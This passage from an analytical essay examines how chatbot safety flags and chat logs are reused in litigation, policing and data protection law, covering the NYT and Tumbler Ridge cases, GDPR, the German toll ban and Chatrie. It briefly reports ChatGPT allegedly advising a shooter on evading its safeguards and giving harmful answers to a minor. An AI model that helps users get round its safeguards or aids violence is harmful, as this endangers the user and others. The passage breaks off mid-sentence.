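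Chats can also hurt the person who sues. A teenager known in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023 over social media addiction, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one conversation he had asked the chatbot what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His own lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). Chats with software generally lack the legal privilege that usually prevents the other side from demanding a person's conversations with a lawyer or therapist.

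Car crash recorders are an older example of safety data becoming evidence. A recorder saves a few seconds of data about a collision, such as the car's speed and whether the driver braked, which helps engineers learn how airbags and other safety equipment performed. Lawyers and police realized the same data could show whether a driver had been speeding, and over many cases they came to use it routinely after serious crashes.

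Chatbot records have not become routine evidence to the same extent. TechSpot reported that a *Washington Post* review found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, though the true number is probably higher because much evidence never becomes public. Lawyers are preparing for more such cases. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains how they might obtain chat logs in civil cases. In most of these, lawyers will probably want the conversation itself rather than the flag. Unlike a speed of 80 miles an hour, a self-harm score of 0.8 means little to a jury until an expert explains the classifier.

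### The New York Times and 20 million chats

A lawsuit can involve the conversations of people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The *New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs so they could measure how often it copied their articles or produced substitutes for them.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused three days later. The president of Spark Innovations tried to join the case to oppose the preservation of all ChatGPT outputs, according to Law360's *OpenAI*. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place despite OpenAI's concerns about users' privacy. A company can therefore keep a promise to delete data within 30 days only if no judge orders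 it to preserve that data.

The parties then argued about how many logs the publishers could have. The publishers had originally requested 1.4 billion, and in July 2025 they asked Wang to order a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, with identifying details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

OpenAI later resisted handing over even all of that sample. It offered instead to search the sample for chats that might contain *Times* articles and to provide summary data on how people used ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, the *Times* rejected both offers (PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times*). The targeted search would have exposed far fewer irrelevant chats, but the publishers would have had to trust their opponent to run it, and a search for copied sentences would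 miss an answer that replaced an article by paraphrasing it.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs on November 7, as Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025) reported. On December 2, she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI told Stein that the scale of the disclosure was "irreconcilable" with the federal rule on proportionality. Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026, concluding that Wang had adequately protected users by limiting the sample, relying on the removal of identifying details and keeping the logs under a protective order.

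OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to the National Law Review, so the sample of 20 million is at most about 0.2% of them. People in the sample may still be identifiable after their names are removed, for example a woman who has written that she is the only midwife on a small island. The law firm Anderson Kill noted that it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed such details.

The firm also reported that the sample left out temporary chats, deleted chats and business customers' chats. So the preservation order had stopped OpenAI from erasing deleted conversations that the publishers did not receive, at least in this sample. Courts often have to order preservation before they know what a case will require, because nobody can recover the data once it is erased. The drawback in this case was that users could not have their chats erased when they asked.

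These orders concerned ordinary conversations, not safety flags. But a judge could apply the same tests of relevance and proportionality to flags, which would be much easier to call relevant in a lawsuit over a death.

### When a flag becomes evidence against the company

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, cited OpenAI's moderation scores. They pointed out that the company's software had rated their son's messages as signs of self-harm, and argued that OpenAI therefore knew he was in danger.

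The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make a similar argument, with stronger support. By September 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Survivors who sued that month accused the company of making a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's complaint alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police about chats that staff had flagged as dangerous (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

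The plaintiffs give different accounts of who overruled the staff. Some suits blame the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, but OpenAI denies this (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia names Altman among the leaders responsible and cites whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026).

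A score alone is much weaker evidence that a company knew of a danger than an employee's recommendation to call the police about a particular user. Most flags for a rare danger can be wrong, even after human review, as the earlier false-positive arithmetic showed. A jury that sees only one flag, on the account of somebody who went on to kill, could easily overestimate how strong a warning it was at the time. OpenAI could correct this impression by showing how many harmless users received the same score, but that would put more people's records into the case.

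Many flags on one person would be stronger evidence than a single flag, though the same error may have caused several of them. A teenager who writes song lyrics about death could trigger the same false alarm every night for a month. The number of flags would then overstate the danger. If a reviewer had read the lyrics, a record of that review could help a jury understand why nobody intervened.

Even if the plaintiffs prove that OpenAI knew of the danger, they must still persuade the court that it had a duty to act. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argues that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

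In a Florida case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that OpenAI also argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument would be harder to make about the Tumbler Ridge attack in Canada, because OpenAI employees read the chats and debated calling the police. Monitoring gave OpenAI a chance to prevent that attack, and failing to use it weakened the company's defense.

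### The Tumbler Ridge unsealing order

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history before the province sued (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). By early December the province had attached the complete logs to its complaint. OpenAI asked the court to keep the chats sealed and gave three reasons.

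On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected blanket sealing:

- OpenAI cited the police investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy.
- It cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed sealing, and nobody there had asserted a privacy interest while the motions were pending for more than a month.
- It cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI had also failed to show that it could not itself consent to the disclosure.

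She called the blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the messages, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

Corley decided only that OpenAI had not made its case about the act, and did not rule out that the act could cover a chatbot. Another company could bring better arguments, and some American investigators seem to assume that the act does apply. Stanford CIS (2026), a center for internet law, examined an affidavit in which a Homeland Security agent cited the act's provisions for ChatGPT prompts and responses.

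The Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, took the ruling as a sign that a company's privacy arguments do little to protect users once a court is involved. This may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI's arguments were unusually weak here. The user was dead, journalists had already quoted her chats, and the government whose privacy law OpenAI invoked wanted them released. A living user who objected in person might do better.

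Corley allowed redactions of practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and of references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that ChatGPT's answers to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the cases.

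She ordered the release for December 8. Bot Mutiny reported that the release covered the complaints and briefs that quote the chats, while the complete logs would wait for a further motion about sealing. The Canadian Press reported that only the conversations about weapons and explosives were held back. On December 8, Owen (2026) reported in *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* that the filings included advice ChatGPT gave the shooter on the day of the attack.

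### Deleting, ignoring or reporting

If a stored flag can help prove that a company knew of a danger, the company's lawyers have a reason to want fewer flags. The company could delete flags sooner or set its software to detect less. It could also report more users, so that nobody can accuse it of ignoring a warning. The cheapest response depends on what courts hold companies liable for.

| If a company is liable for | It saves money by |
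|---|---|
| Ignoring dangers its staff knew about | Detecting less, or showing staff fewer flags |
| Missing dangers it should have found | Detecting more and recording how it responded |
| Failing to report a flagged attacker | Reporting doubtful cases |
| Reading or reporting too much | Reviewing and reporting less |

Deleting records gives a company only limited protection in a lawsuit. A company can generally set a short retention period in advance, but it can't start erasing relevant flags once it expects to be sued. Deletion can also remove evidence the company needs. Anthropic, for instance, may keep a classifier's score for years after deleting the text, and would then be unable to show that a conversation rated as dangerous was a short story.

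OpenAI is already using the Tumbler Ridge logs to defend itself, which it could not do if it had deleted the chats. It says the plaintiffs quote the logs selectively. By the company's count, ChatGPT turned the shooter down over 1,800 times and urged her to seek professional help on over 500 occasions. OpenAI also disputes the claim that updates in the fall of 2025 made violent content easier to get. After a series of safer answers, the shooter complained about the new version and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to OpenAI.

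Detecting less would protect a company only if courts required proof that it knew about a particular user. If they asked what a careful company would have known, switching off the classifier would itself look careless. Laws that require chatbots to recognize suicidal users also give companies less reason to avoid knowing. Less obviously, a company could limit what it knows by letting software respond to every flag without showing any to employees. This might be good for privacy, and even for users if the automatic response worked well, but nobody would catch the cases the software misjudged.

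A simple calculation shows how liability could encourage excessive reporting. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user will attack, *L* the company's loss if it fails to report an attacker, and *c* its cost for reporting a harmless person. If a report would always prevent the attack, the company saves money by reporting whenever

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*L* + *c*).

If an unreported attack would cost the company $100 million and a needless report would cost it only $10,000 in staff time, the company should report anyone with more than about a 0.01% chance of attacking. About 0.09% of the 1.2 million unreviewed loose flags in the earlier example were correct, so the company would send all of them to the police. If harmless people could sue over police visits, and each needless report therefore cost the company $1 million, the cutoff would rise to about 1% and the company would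 need to review the flags before reporting anyone.

These sums are invented, and real reports often fail to prevent anything. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the reported person, which a company will tend to ignore because it doesn't have to pay for it.

Liability can also discourage companies from reviewing conversations. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about their privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). But after an attack, a company can face dozens of wealthy or sympathetic plaintiffs and a provincial government with its own lawyers, while someone who had an unpleasant visit from the police over a flagged conversation may not think a lawsuit is worth the trouble.

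OpenAI's looser referral criteria fit the prediction that it would report more, but Canadian ministers were also pressing for change, so it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. There is no public evidence that a chatbot company has deleted flags earlier or weakened its classifiers to avoid liability. Outsiders would struggle to detect either change, especially if the company gave privacy as the reason.

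British Columbia is also asking for a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. If the province wins the order, OpenAI would have to design part of its safety system to meet the court's requirements, so litigation would affect the monitoring directly as well as through the company's fear of damages.

### What litigation can reveal

The lawsuits have already revealed more to the public about OpenAI's safety failures than the company's voluntary statements did. In March 2026, outsiders could not examine the chats behind Eby's claim that the attack was preventable, but nine months later they could read parts of them. Journalists also contributed. *Mother Jones* had used unnamed sources to report that ChatGPT advised the shooter on evading its safeguards. But reporters need someone willing to leak, while a court can compel a company to produce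 records and make witnesses answer questions under oath.

This is a substantial benefit, and in a lawsuit over a death it will often outweigh the reasons for secrecy. A company that could keep all its flags confidential would be the only judge of whether it had acted on them properly. The argument for publishing everything is weaker. R.K.C.'s question about his father might help the defense estimate what his claim is worth, but the public didn't need to read it.

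If the logs are published selectively, each side will choose the passages that help it. The plaintiffs can quote the worst answers, and OpenAI can count refusals without saying how many prompts ChatGPT answered. A count of 1,800 refusals would be a fairly good record if the shooter sent 2,000 violent prompts, but a terrible one if she sent 20,000. Experts with access to the complete logs under a protective order could check both sides' claims and report the totals without publishing every message.

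## Legal limits on reuse and whether they held

A protective order limits what lawyers may do with chats that a judge has already let them see. Other legal rules try to prevent the new use altogether. The best evidence that such a rule works is a case in which someone powerful wanted the data and the rule stopped them from getting it. Many rules have never been tested this way, and strict wording alone doesn't reliably predict how judges will interpret a rule during a murder investigation.

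### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its purpose limitation rule, Article 5(1)(b), requires companies to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to process it further in ways incompatible with them. A company that gave only "safety" as its purpose might break this rule even before reusing any data. In 2013, under the GDPR's predecessor, European data protection authorities advised that purposes as general as IT security are usually too vague.

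The rule still allows compatible new uses. Article 6(4) lists what a company must consider when it decides whether a use is compatible:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, and whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption, or replacing names with codes

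The factors give different results for different uses of the self-harm flag on the 16-year-old who wrote that nobody would notice if she disappeared. If the company uses the flag to measure the classifier's accuracy, the new purpose is close to the original one, nothing happens to the girl, and engineers don't need her name. If it sells the flag to a life insurer, almost every factor counts against the sale. An alert to her mother is harder to judge because it is closely linked to the original purpose but could have serious consequences. The GDPR doesn't assign weights to the factors, so two regulators could reasonably disagree about the alert.

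The flag probably also counts as health data, which Article 9 bars companies from processing unless one of ten exceptions applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if it reveals something about a person only indirectly. The insurer would therefore need the girl's explicit consent or a specific legal basis. The exception for saving a life applies only when someone is physically or legally unable to consent, so it fits an unconscious patient better than an adult using a chatbot. Another exception covers legal claims, so Article 9 does little to prevent a flag from being used in a lawsuit.

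Legislators can also permit a new use. Article 23 lets the EU and its member states restrict many of the GDPR's rights and duties for aims such as public security, criminal investigation and the enforcement of civil claims, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Under Article 6(4), a company can skip the compatibility test if the new use rests on such a law. A parliament could require chatbot companies to send violence flags to police. Opponents could then no longer argue that the purposes were incompatible and would have to argue that the law was disproportionate. Even without a new law, the GDPR's preamble treats reporting a possible crime to the authorities in individual cases as a legitimate interest of the company.

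Nothing above shows whether purpose limitation would stop a detective from obtaining existing flags, but a German database of trucks provides evidence on this question.

### The German truck toll

Germany has charged heavy trucks for using its motorways since January 2005. A device in the truck finds its position by satellite and reports the route to the operator, Toll Collect. The records show which truck drove where and when, and the data from roadside checks can include a picture of the vehicle and the driver's name. Police could use this information to reconstruct a driver's movements.

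Germany's original truck toll law allowed toll data to be used only for collecting and enforcing the toll. In August 2003, more than a year before the toll began, someone stole a container truck that already carried a Toll Collect device. A local court in Gummersbach read the restriction narrowly, in light of the rules that let investigators obtain telecommunications data, and ordered the seizure of the truck's toll data. According to *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2005), a paper by the German parliament's research service, the federal data protection commissioner then asked parliament to clarify the law, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence that rules out any transfer, use or seizure of the data under other legal provisions.

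That sentence mattered because Germany's general data protection law would have allowed the data to be used to prosecute crimes, as an exception to its own purpose limitation rule. The research service concluded that the toll law took precedence over both the general law and the code of criminal procedure, because it was more specific and parliament had deliberately excluded the other two.

On November 17, 2005, soon after the wording changed, two trucks ran over and killed a parking attendant at a truck stop. Suspicion fell on the drivers of two similar trucks with Dutch license plates, but the new wording barred investigators from using the toll data to look for them. The interior minister said the ministry was drafting a bill to lift the restriction. Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, objected in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that parliament had approved the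 toll system only on condition that nobody used the data for anything else.

The research service considered whether the constitution required an exception, since the state has a duty to prosecute crimes. It found no sufficient reason for one in this case, because nothing showed that toll data was the only way to solve the killing. If it had been the only way to solve a murder, the ban could have raised constitutional doubts. Even then, judges could not have read an exception into the law, because they may not reinterpret a law against its wording and parliament's clear intention. The service suggested that parliament consider bringing the toll law closer to the general rules.

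In July 2006 an 18-year-old student was murdered, and her body was found beside a motorway parking area in Kassel. The evidence pointed to a truck driver. Investigators said that truck toll data could have been decisive in solving both her killing and the parking attendant's quickly. That October the government told parliament that it favored opening the data for criminal prosecution and possibly for preventing danger (Bundesregierung, *Nutzung von LKW-Mautdaten für Fahndungszwecke*, 2006). By then police had arrested a driver in the Kassel case after publishing a composite picture. They had still not identified the drivers in the parking attendant's case, so the ban on using the data may have hindered that investigation.

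The ban nevertheless remained. Seventeen years later, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2023) noted that toll data could still be used for other purposes only in anonymized form. The bill would allow some uses of data with names replaced by codes, such as measuring how full truck parking areas were. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) would let drivers register trips with a phone app and add to the data the authorities collect, but none of its amendments would open the records to police.

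Germany's toll law is the clearest example of a legal safeguard that held. Police wanted toll data for murder investigations and had the federal government's support, but they did not get it. The law's wording seems to have helped, because it specifically rules out seizure and the use of other laws. Germany's infection law also limited contact records to tracing, yet senior prosecutors approved using them in some serious cases. The toll law leaves much less room for such exceptions.

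Requests to use toll data for less serious purposes continue. In July 2026 the German haulage association BGL listed opening the data for cabotage checks among its lobbying aims (*Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße*, 2026). Cabotage is domestic haulage by foreign trucks, which EU rules limit. If parliament agreed, data that it had kept off limits in murder cases would be used to police competition between hauliers.

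A 2016 killing in Endingen shows both the value of toll data and a limit of the German ban. Police linked the rape and murder of a 27-year-old jogger there to the 2014 killing of a French student in Kufstein, Austria. Austria gave them more than 50,000 toll records from Kufstein, according to the news site stol.it. The killer had used an iron bar from a particular make of truck, so investigators combined this clue with the toll records and contacted haulage companies in the region. One company led them to a driver whose phone had been near the scene in Endingen. He confessed at his trial to killing the jogger, Fox News reported.

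The German ban on reuse covered German toll records but not Austrian ones. A law that protected only the flags a classifier puts on chatbot conversations could have a similar gap, because police might obtain the conversations and run their own classifier on them.

### Statistical secrecy and the US census

Governments have long made similar promises to people who answer official surveys. In August 2006 the regional court in Hannover ruled that investigators generally may not seize an individual's statistical records as evidence in a criminal case, and that searching a statistics office for them is unlawful. Häring (2007), in *Keine Beschlagnahme statistischer Einzeldaten in Strafverfahren*, noted that no court had settled before how statistical secrecy related to the general duty to provide information in criminal investigations.

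The US census has a similar rule, but Congress once suspended it. By 1940, federal law restricted answers to statistical use. In March 1942, the Second War Powers Act let the Census Bureau share information about individuals with other agencies for the war effort. In 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The bureau had also supplied counts of Japanese Americans in small districts, which helped the army remove them from the West Coast. Those counts contained no names, so confidentiality would not have prevented their use.

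The wartime power expired in 1947 and the old protection returned, but this was too late for people whose details the bureau had already shared. Congress had changed the law after they answered the census, when they could no longer withdraw their answers.

The restored rule had mixed results in court. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission obtain a paper company's own copies of its census reports, because the law protected only the originals. Congress extended the protection to copies the next year. In 1982 the Court refused to let local governments have census address lists, which they wanted as evidence that the 1980 count had missed people. The ban therefore held against public authorities that sued for the data with quite sympathetic reasons, but Congress could still override it.

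A dedicated ban at least requires legislators to vote before it can be lifted. Congress had to pass the Second War Powers Act, whereas the Gummersbach judge only had to reinterpret an existing law. This requirement may offer little protection during a war or after a terrorist attack, when a majority may gladly vote for the change.

### What American companies may disclose

No comparable American statute protects chatbot flags. The closest is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote mainly for email and remote data processing. It bars the providers it covers from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' communications, with several exceptions. The act is part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which also governs a company's own monitoring. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, lists consent, ordinary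 business activity and protection of the provider's rights and property among the wider act's exceptions.

The emergency exception matters most for referrals. It allows a provider to disclose a communication if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to anyone, including the user, requires disclosure without delay. The exception does not oblige the provider to disclose anything.

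The emergency exception easily covers a man who writes that he has loaded a gun and is driving to his former office. It fits less well when someone has written about attacks for weeks without mentioning a date. Because OpenAI reads "imminent" more loosely, it could go beyond the exception. It might then rely on users' consent, which companies usually claim to have obtained through their privacy policies. De Mello Barreto notes that people often question whether such consent is legally sufficient.

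The act treats contents more strictly than other records. A provider can generally give non-content records, such as subscription dates, to anyone except the government without a legal demand. The law defines contents to include information about the meaning of a communication. That seems to cover a self-harm flag, because a label such as "suicidal" mainly describes what the user's messages mean. An advertiser might still argue that the flag is a non-content record because the company wrote it.

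Courts have generally refused to make providers give civil litigants the contents of users' messages, because the act has no exception for civil subpoenas. In 2006, a California appeals court blocked Apple's subpoena for emails held by a news site's email provider. Apple wanted to find out who had leaked information about an unreleased product. Litigants can still demand messages from the person who wrote or received them.

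These limits apply only if the act covers chatbots. When OpenAI cited the act to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed, the judge found that the company had not shown that it applied. If other courts decide that it does not, chatbot users will lose its limits on voluntary disclosure and its barrier to civil subpoenas. Congress could settle the question by naming chatbots in the statute.

### Police demands after *Chatrie*

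The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. To search for evidence of a crime, police usually need a warrant based on probable cause. But under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialed phone numbers, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. Applied strictly, the doctrine would leave every chatbot conversation unprotected.

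The Supreme Court declined to extend the third-party doctrine to phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It reasoned that these records are extremely revealing and that people don't share them with a phone company in any ordinary sense. De Mello Barreto argued in 2025 that chats are at least as intimate as location records, but saw a weakness in the comparison because a phone reports its location automatically, while a chatbot user chooses what to type.

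The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) made that weakness less important. The case concerned Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes so that users could, for instance, look up a restaurant they had visited. Police began using it to find suspects by drawing a boundary around a crime scene and asking Google who had been there. Google received its first such "geofence" warrant in 2016, and the number grew to 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

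After someone robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for location data on every phone within 150 meters during one hour. They eventually got three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History feature. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three on June 29, 2026. Justice Elena Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. She wrote that almost everything on a phone requires some choice to use it, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

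*Chatrie* decided only the status of location data, but this reasoning is easy to apply to chatbot conversations, and the woman in Florida called her use of AI a "diary." However, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court found in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records, as Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, pointed out. A question typed into ChatGPT can resemble either a search or a diary entry. The legal status of a flag is less certain than that of the chat. The government could argue that the flag is the company's own business record, although *Carpenter* protected records that phone companies had made for business reasons.

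Even when the Fourth Amendment applies, it usually requires only a warrant. The Court left open whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid. In a concurring opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that officers first asked for further data on all 19 phones found in the area and narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. The data they received included trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Google did more than the Court to end these requests by moving Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

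After a shooting, police could similarly ask a chatbot company for everyone in the city whose account had a violence flag that week. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that *Chatrie* may affect other searches of large databases, such as demands for everyone who looked up a particular phrase, but that it is still unclear whether police can write a valid geofence warrant. Under the invented loose threshold, a city with a million chatbot users would produce about 1,000 violence flags a week, perhaps one of them for someone actually planning violence. A judge who knew those figures should hesitate to find probable cause to search all 1,000 accounts.

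### Searches by private companies

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't apply when a company searches its users' data for its own reasons. Under the private search doctrine, if OpenAI's reviewers read a threat and refer it to police, officers without a warrant can read the same messages but may not search further than the company did. Two cases about child abuse images show how much can depend on what the company looked at.

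In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software found that one of four images attached to an email matched a known child abuse image. AOL sent the unopened email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened the message and all four attachments. The federal appeals court in Denver ruled that the center was part of the government or acted for it, and that the analyst had searched more than AOL had.

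In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's attachments with images that Google employees had seen before, but nobody at the company opened his files. A police officer then viewed them without a warrant. The federal appeals court in San Francisco found that this went beyond Google's search and overturned Wilson's federal conviction. A California appeals court had already reached the opposite conclusion about the same search in a separate prosecution, and some other federal courts disagree with *Wilson*. In *Ackerman*, prosecutors could ultimately use the evidence because the authorities had acted in good faith.

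If *Wilson* were applied to chats, police would need a warrant to read a conversation that only software had flagged, but probably not one that a reviewer had already read. Human review would therefore make it easier for police to use a conversation, even though it also protects users from mistaken referrals. If a reviewer forwarded three messages, that would still not give police the right to read the rest of the account.

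The law also has to leave the company free not to search. American law requires providers to report child abuse material they discover but does not require them to look for it. Courts have upheld this arrangement because searching is voluntary. A federal appeals court explained in *United States v. Rosenow*, quoted by de Mello Barreto, that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching."

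If Congress ordered chatbot companies to scan every conversation for crimes and report the results, a defendant could argue that the company was acting as a government agent. The scan would then be a government search of millions of people, with no warrant and no reason to suspect any one of them. If a judge agreed, prosecutors could lose the flagged message and any evidence police found because of it, which could make some violent people harder to convict.

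This danger is serious but not certain. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated railroads as government agents when they tested workers for drugs under federal rules, but it upheld the tests because they served safety rather than ordinary policing. Courts can also admit evidence that police obtained while reasonably relying on a law later held unconstitutional. The safety argument would help defend a state law that requires chatbots to detect suicidal users and offer them a helpline, but it would be much weaker if the law also required sending the results to detectives. Prosecutors therefore have their own reason to keep compulsory safety checks separate from police work.

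De Mello Barreto warns that if scanning is voluntary, a duty to report only what a company finds may encourage it to stop looking. An alternative discussed in the commentary is compulsory record-keeping, modeled on a banking law that the Supreme Court upheld in 1974 partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. De Mello Barreto suggests limiting such a system to catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, with deletion deadlines and a ban on police use of the records for anything else. The German experience suggests that this ban should explicitly rule out seizure under other laws.

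### What happens when someone breaks the rules

A rule also needs a remedy that affects the person tempted to break it.

| Remedy | Whom it mainly restrains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of evidence | Police and prosecutors | Helps only people facing trial, and has exceptions |
| Criminal penalties | Individual officials and employees | A prosecutor has to bring the case |
| Fines | Companies | They may cost less than the reuse earned |
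| Deletion orders | Whoever holds the data | They can't undo a use that has already happened |

Chatrie won in the Supreme Court but will probably gain nothing from the ruling. American courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant proves defective, and NC Criminal Law expects this exception to apply. Even if the evidence were excluded, the owners of the other 18 phones would gain nothing. The Stored Communications Act offers even weaker protection, because violating it doesn't by itself keep evidence out of a criminal trial, though the user can sue for damages.

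Criminal penalties could deter an officer who doesn't care whether a case reaches trial. Singapore and Australia made misuse of contact-tracing data punishable by prison. But prosecutors have to enforce these penalties, and they may have wanted the data themselves. In the Mainz case, prosecutors used the Luca records and later conceded that this was unlawful.

Fines have more effect on companies than on police, who can still obtain data with a valid warrant. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for breaking its basic principles, so a company with revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €2 billion. Actual fines can be far smaller, and Twitter's American penalty came to about a dollar per affected user.

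European regulators can order a company to erase data, and the FTC has made some companies delete algorithms trained on data they obtained improperly. The FTC's remedy would have suited the Crisis Text Line case, because Loris had trained software on the messages. A deletion order to a company doesn't cover copies that police or opposing lawyers already hold, and it can conflict with a court order to preserve the same records.

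Civil courts are the hardest to restrain. They can obtain data despite a company's promises, the GDPR has exceptions for legal claims, and the exclusionary rule usually doesn't apply in civil cases. The most reliable limits are statutes that explicitly cover court proceedings, such as the US census law and Western Australia's ban on using check-in records as evidence. Congress could pass a similar statute for chatbot flags, covering warrants, subpoenas, discovery, copies and the underlying conversations, with an exception for emergencies.

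Under a statute that strict, for example, the Tumbler Ridge families could not have used the shooter's chats against OpenAI. Legislators could avoid this serious drawback by prohibiting the use of flags against the user, while still allowing a user or victim to use them in a suit against the company that made them.

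## Technical and organizational limits on reuse

A court can order a company to hand over a flag only if one was created. OpenAI keeps enough data to be exposed to such orders. According to *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025), Sam Altman said in July 2025 that a lawsuit could force the company to produce users' most sensitive chats, and called this "very screwed up." A company can reduce this exposure by building its monitoring so that there is less to hand over. It can also restrict what its own staff do with the data, although it can usually change those restrictions without outside approval.

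### Keeping less

The simplest design acts on a score without storing it. The software rates a message, the chatbot displays a helpline number, and the software discards the score with the rest of the calculation. A detective who asks for the score a week later can't get it, and neither can an insurer that buys the company in five years.

This design protects the score but not the conversation it was computed from. If the message is still in the user's chat history, police with a warrant can read it or run their own classifier on it. The design also doesn't prevent immediate reuse, since an advertising system could read the score before it disappears.

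A company that needs records only temporarily can delete them on a schedule. OpenAI says in its help page on consumer data that it keeps temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history, for up to 30 days for safety. Its 30-day limit for removing deleted chats doesn't apply to chats it has already de-identified and disconnected from the user's account, so a copy prepared for training could remain after the original is deleted.

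Retention also determines how many flags a thief or a new owner of the company would get at once. A company that creates *f* flags a week and keeps each for *T* weeks holds *f* × *T* flags at any time. The loose classifier in the earlier invented example produced about 1.2 million flags a week. The company would hold about 5 million flags with 30-day retention, 125 million with two years, and almost 440 million with seven years, the longest that Anthropic may keep a score.

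Short retention periods work best against late requests, when the data may already be deleted. They do little against a detective who asks for it within days of the conversation, and a preservation order can suspend deletion.

### Keeping the text from the operator

On-device classification runs the detector on the user's phone, as Apple did with its warnings for children about explicit pictures. The company receives no flags, so it has none to sell or hand over. But most chatbots run on the company's servers, which still receive the messages. On-device classification protects users much more fully if the chatbot also runs on the phone, but models small enough to do that are generally less capable.

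End-to-end encryption has a similar limitation, because the chatbot company's server is the recipient and has to decrypt a message to answer it.

Confidential computing tries to solve this problem by letting a server process text that its operator can't read. A typical system works as follows:

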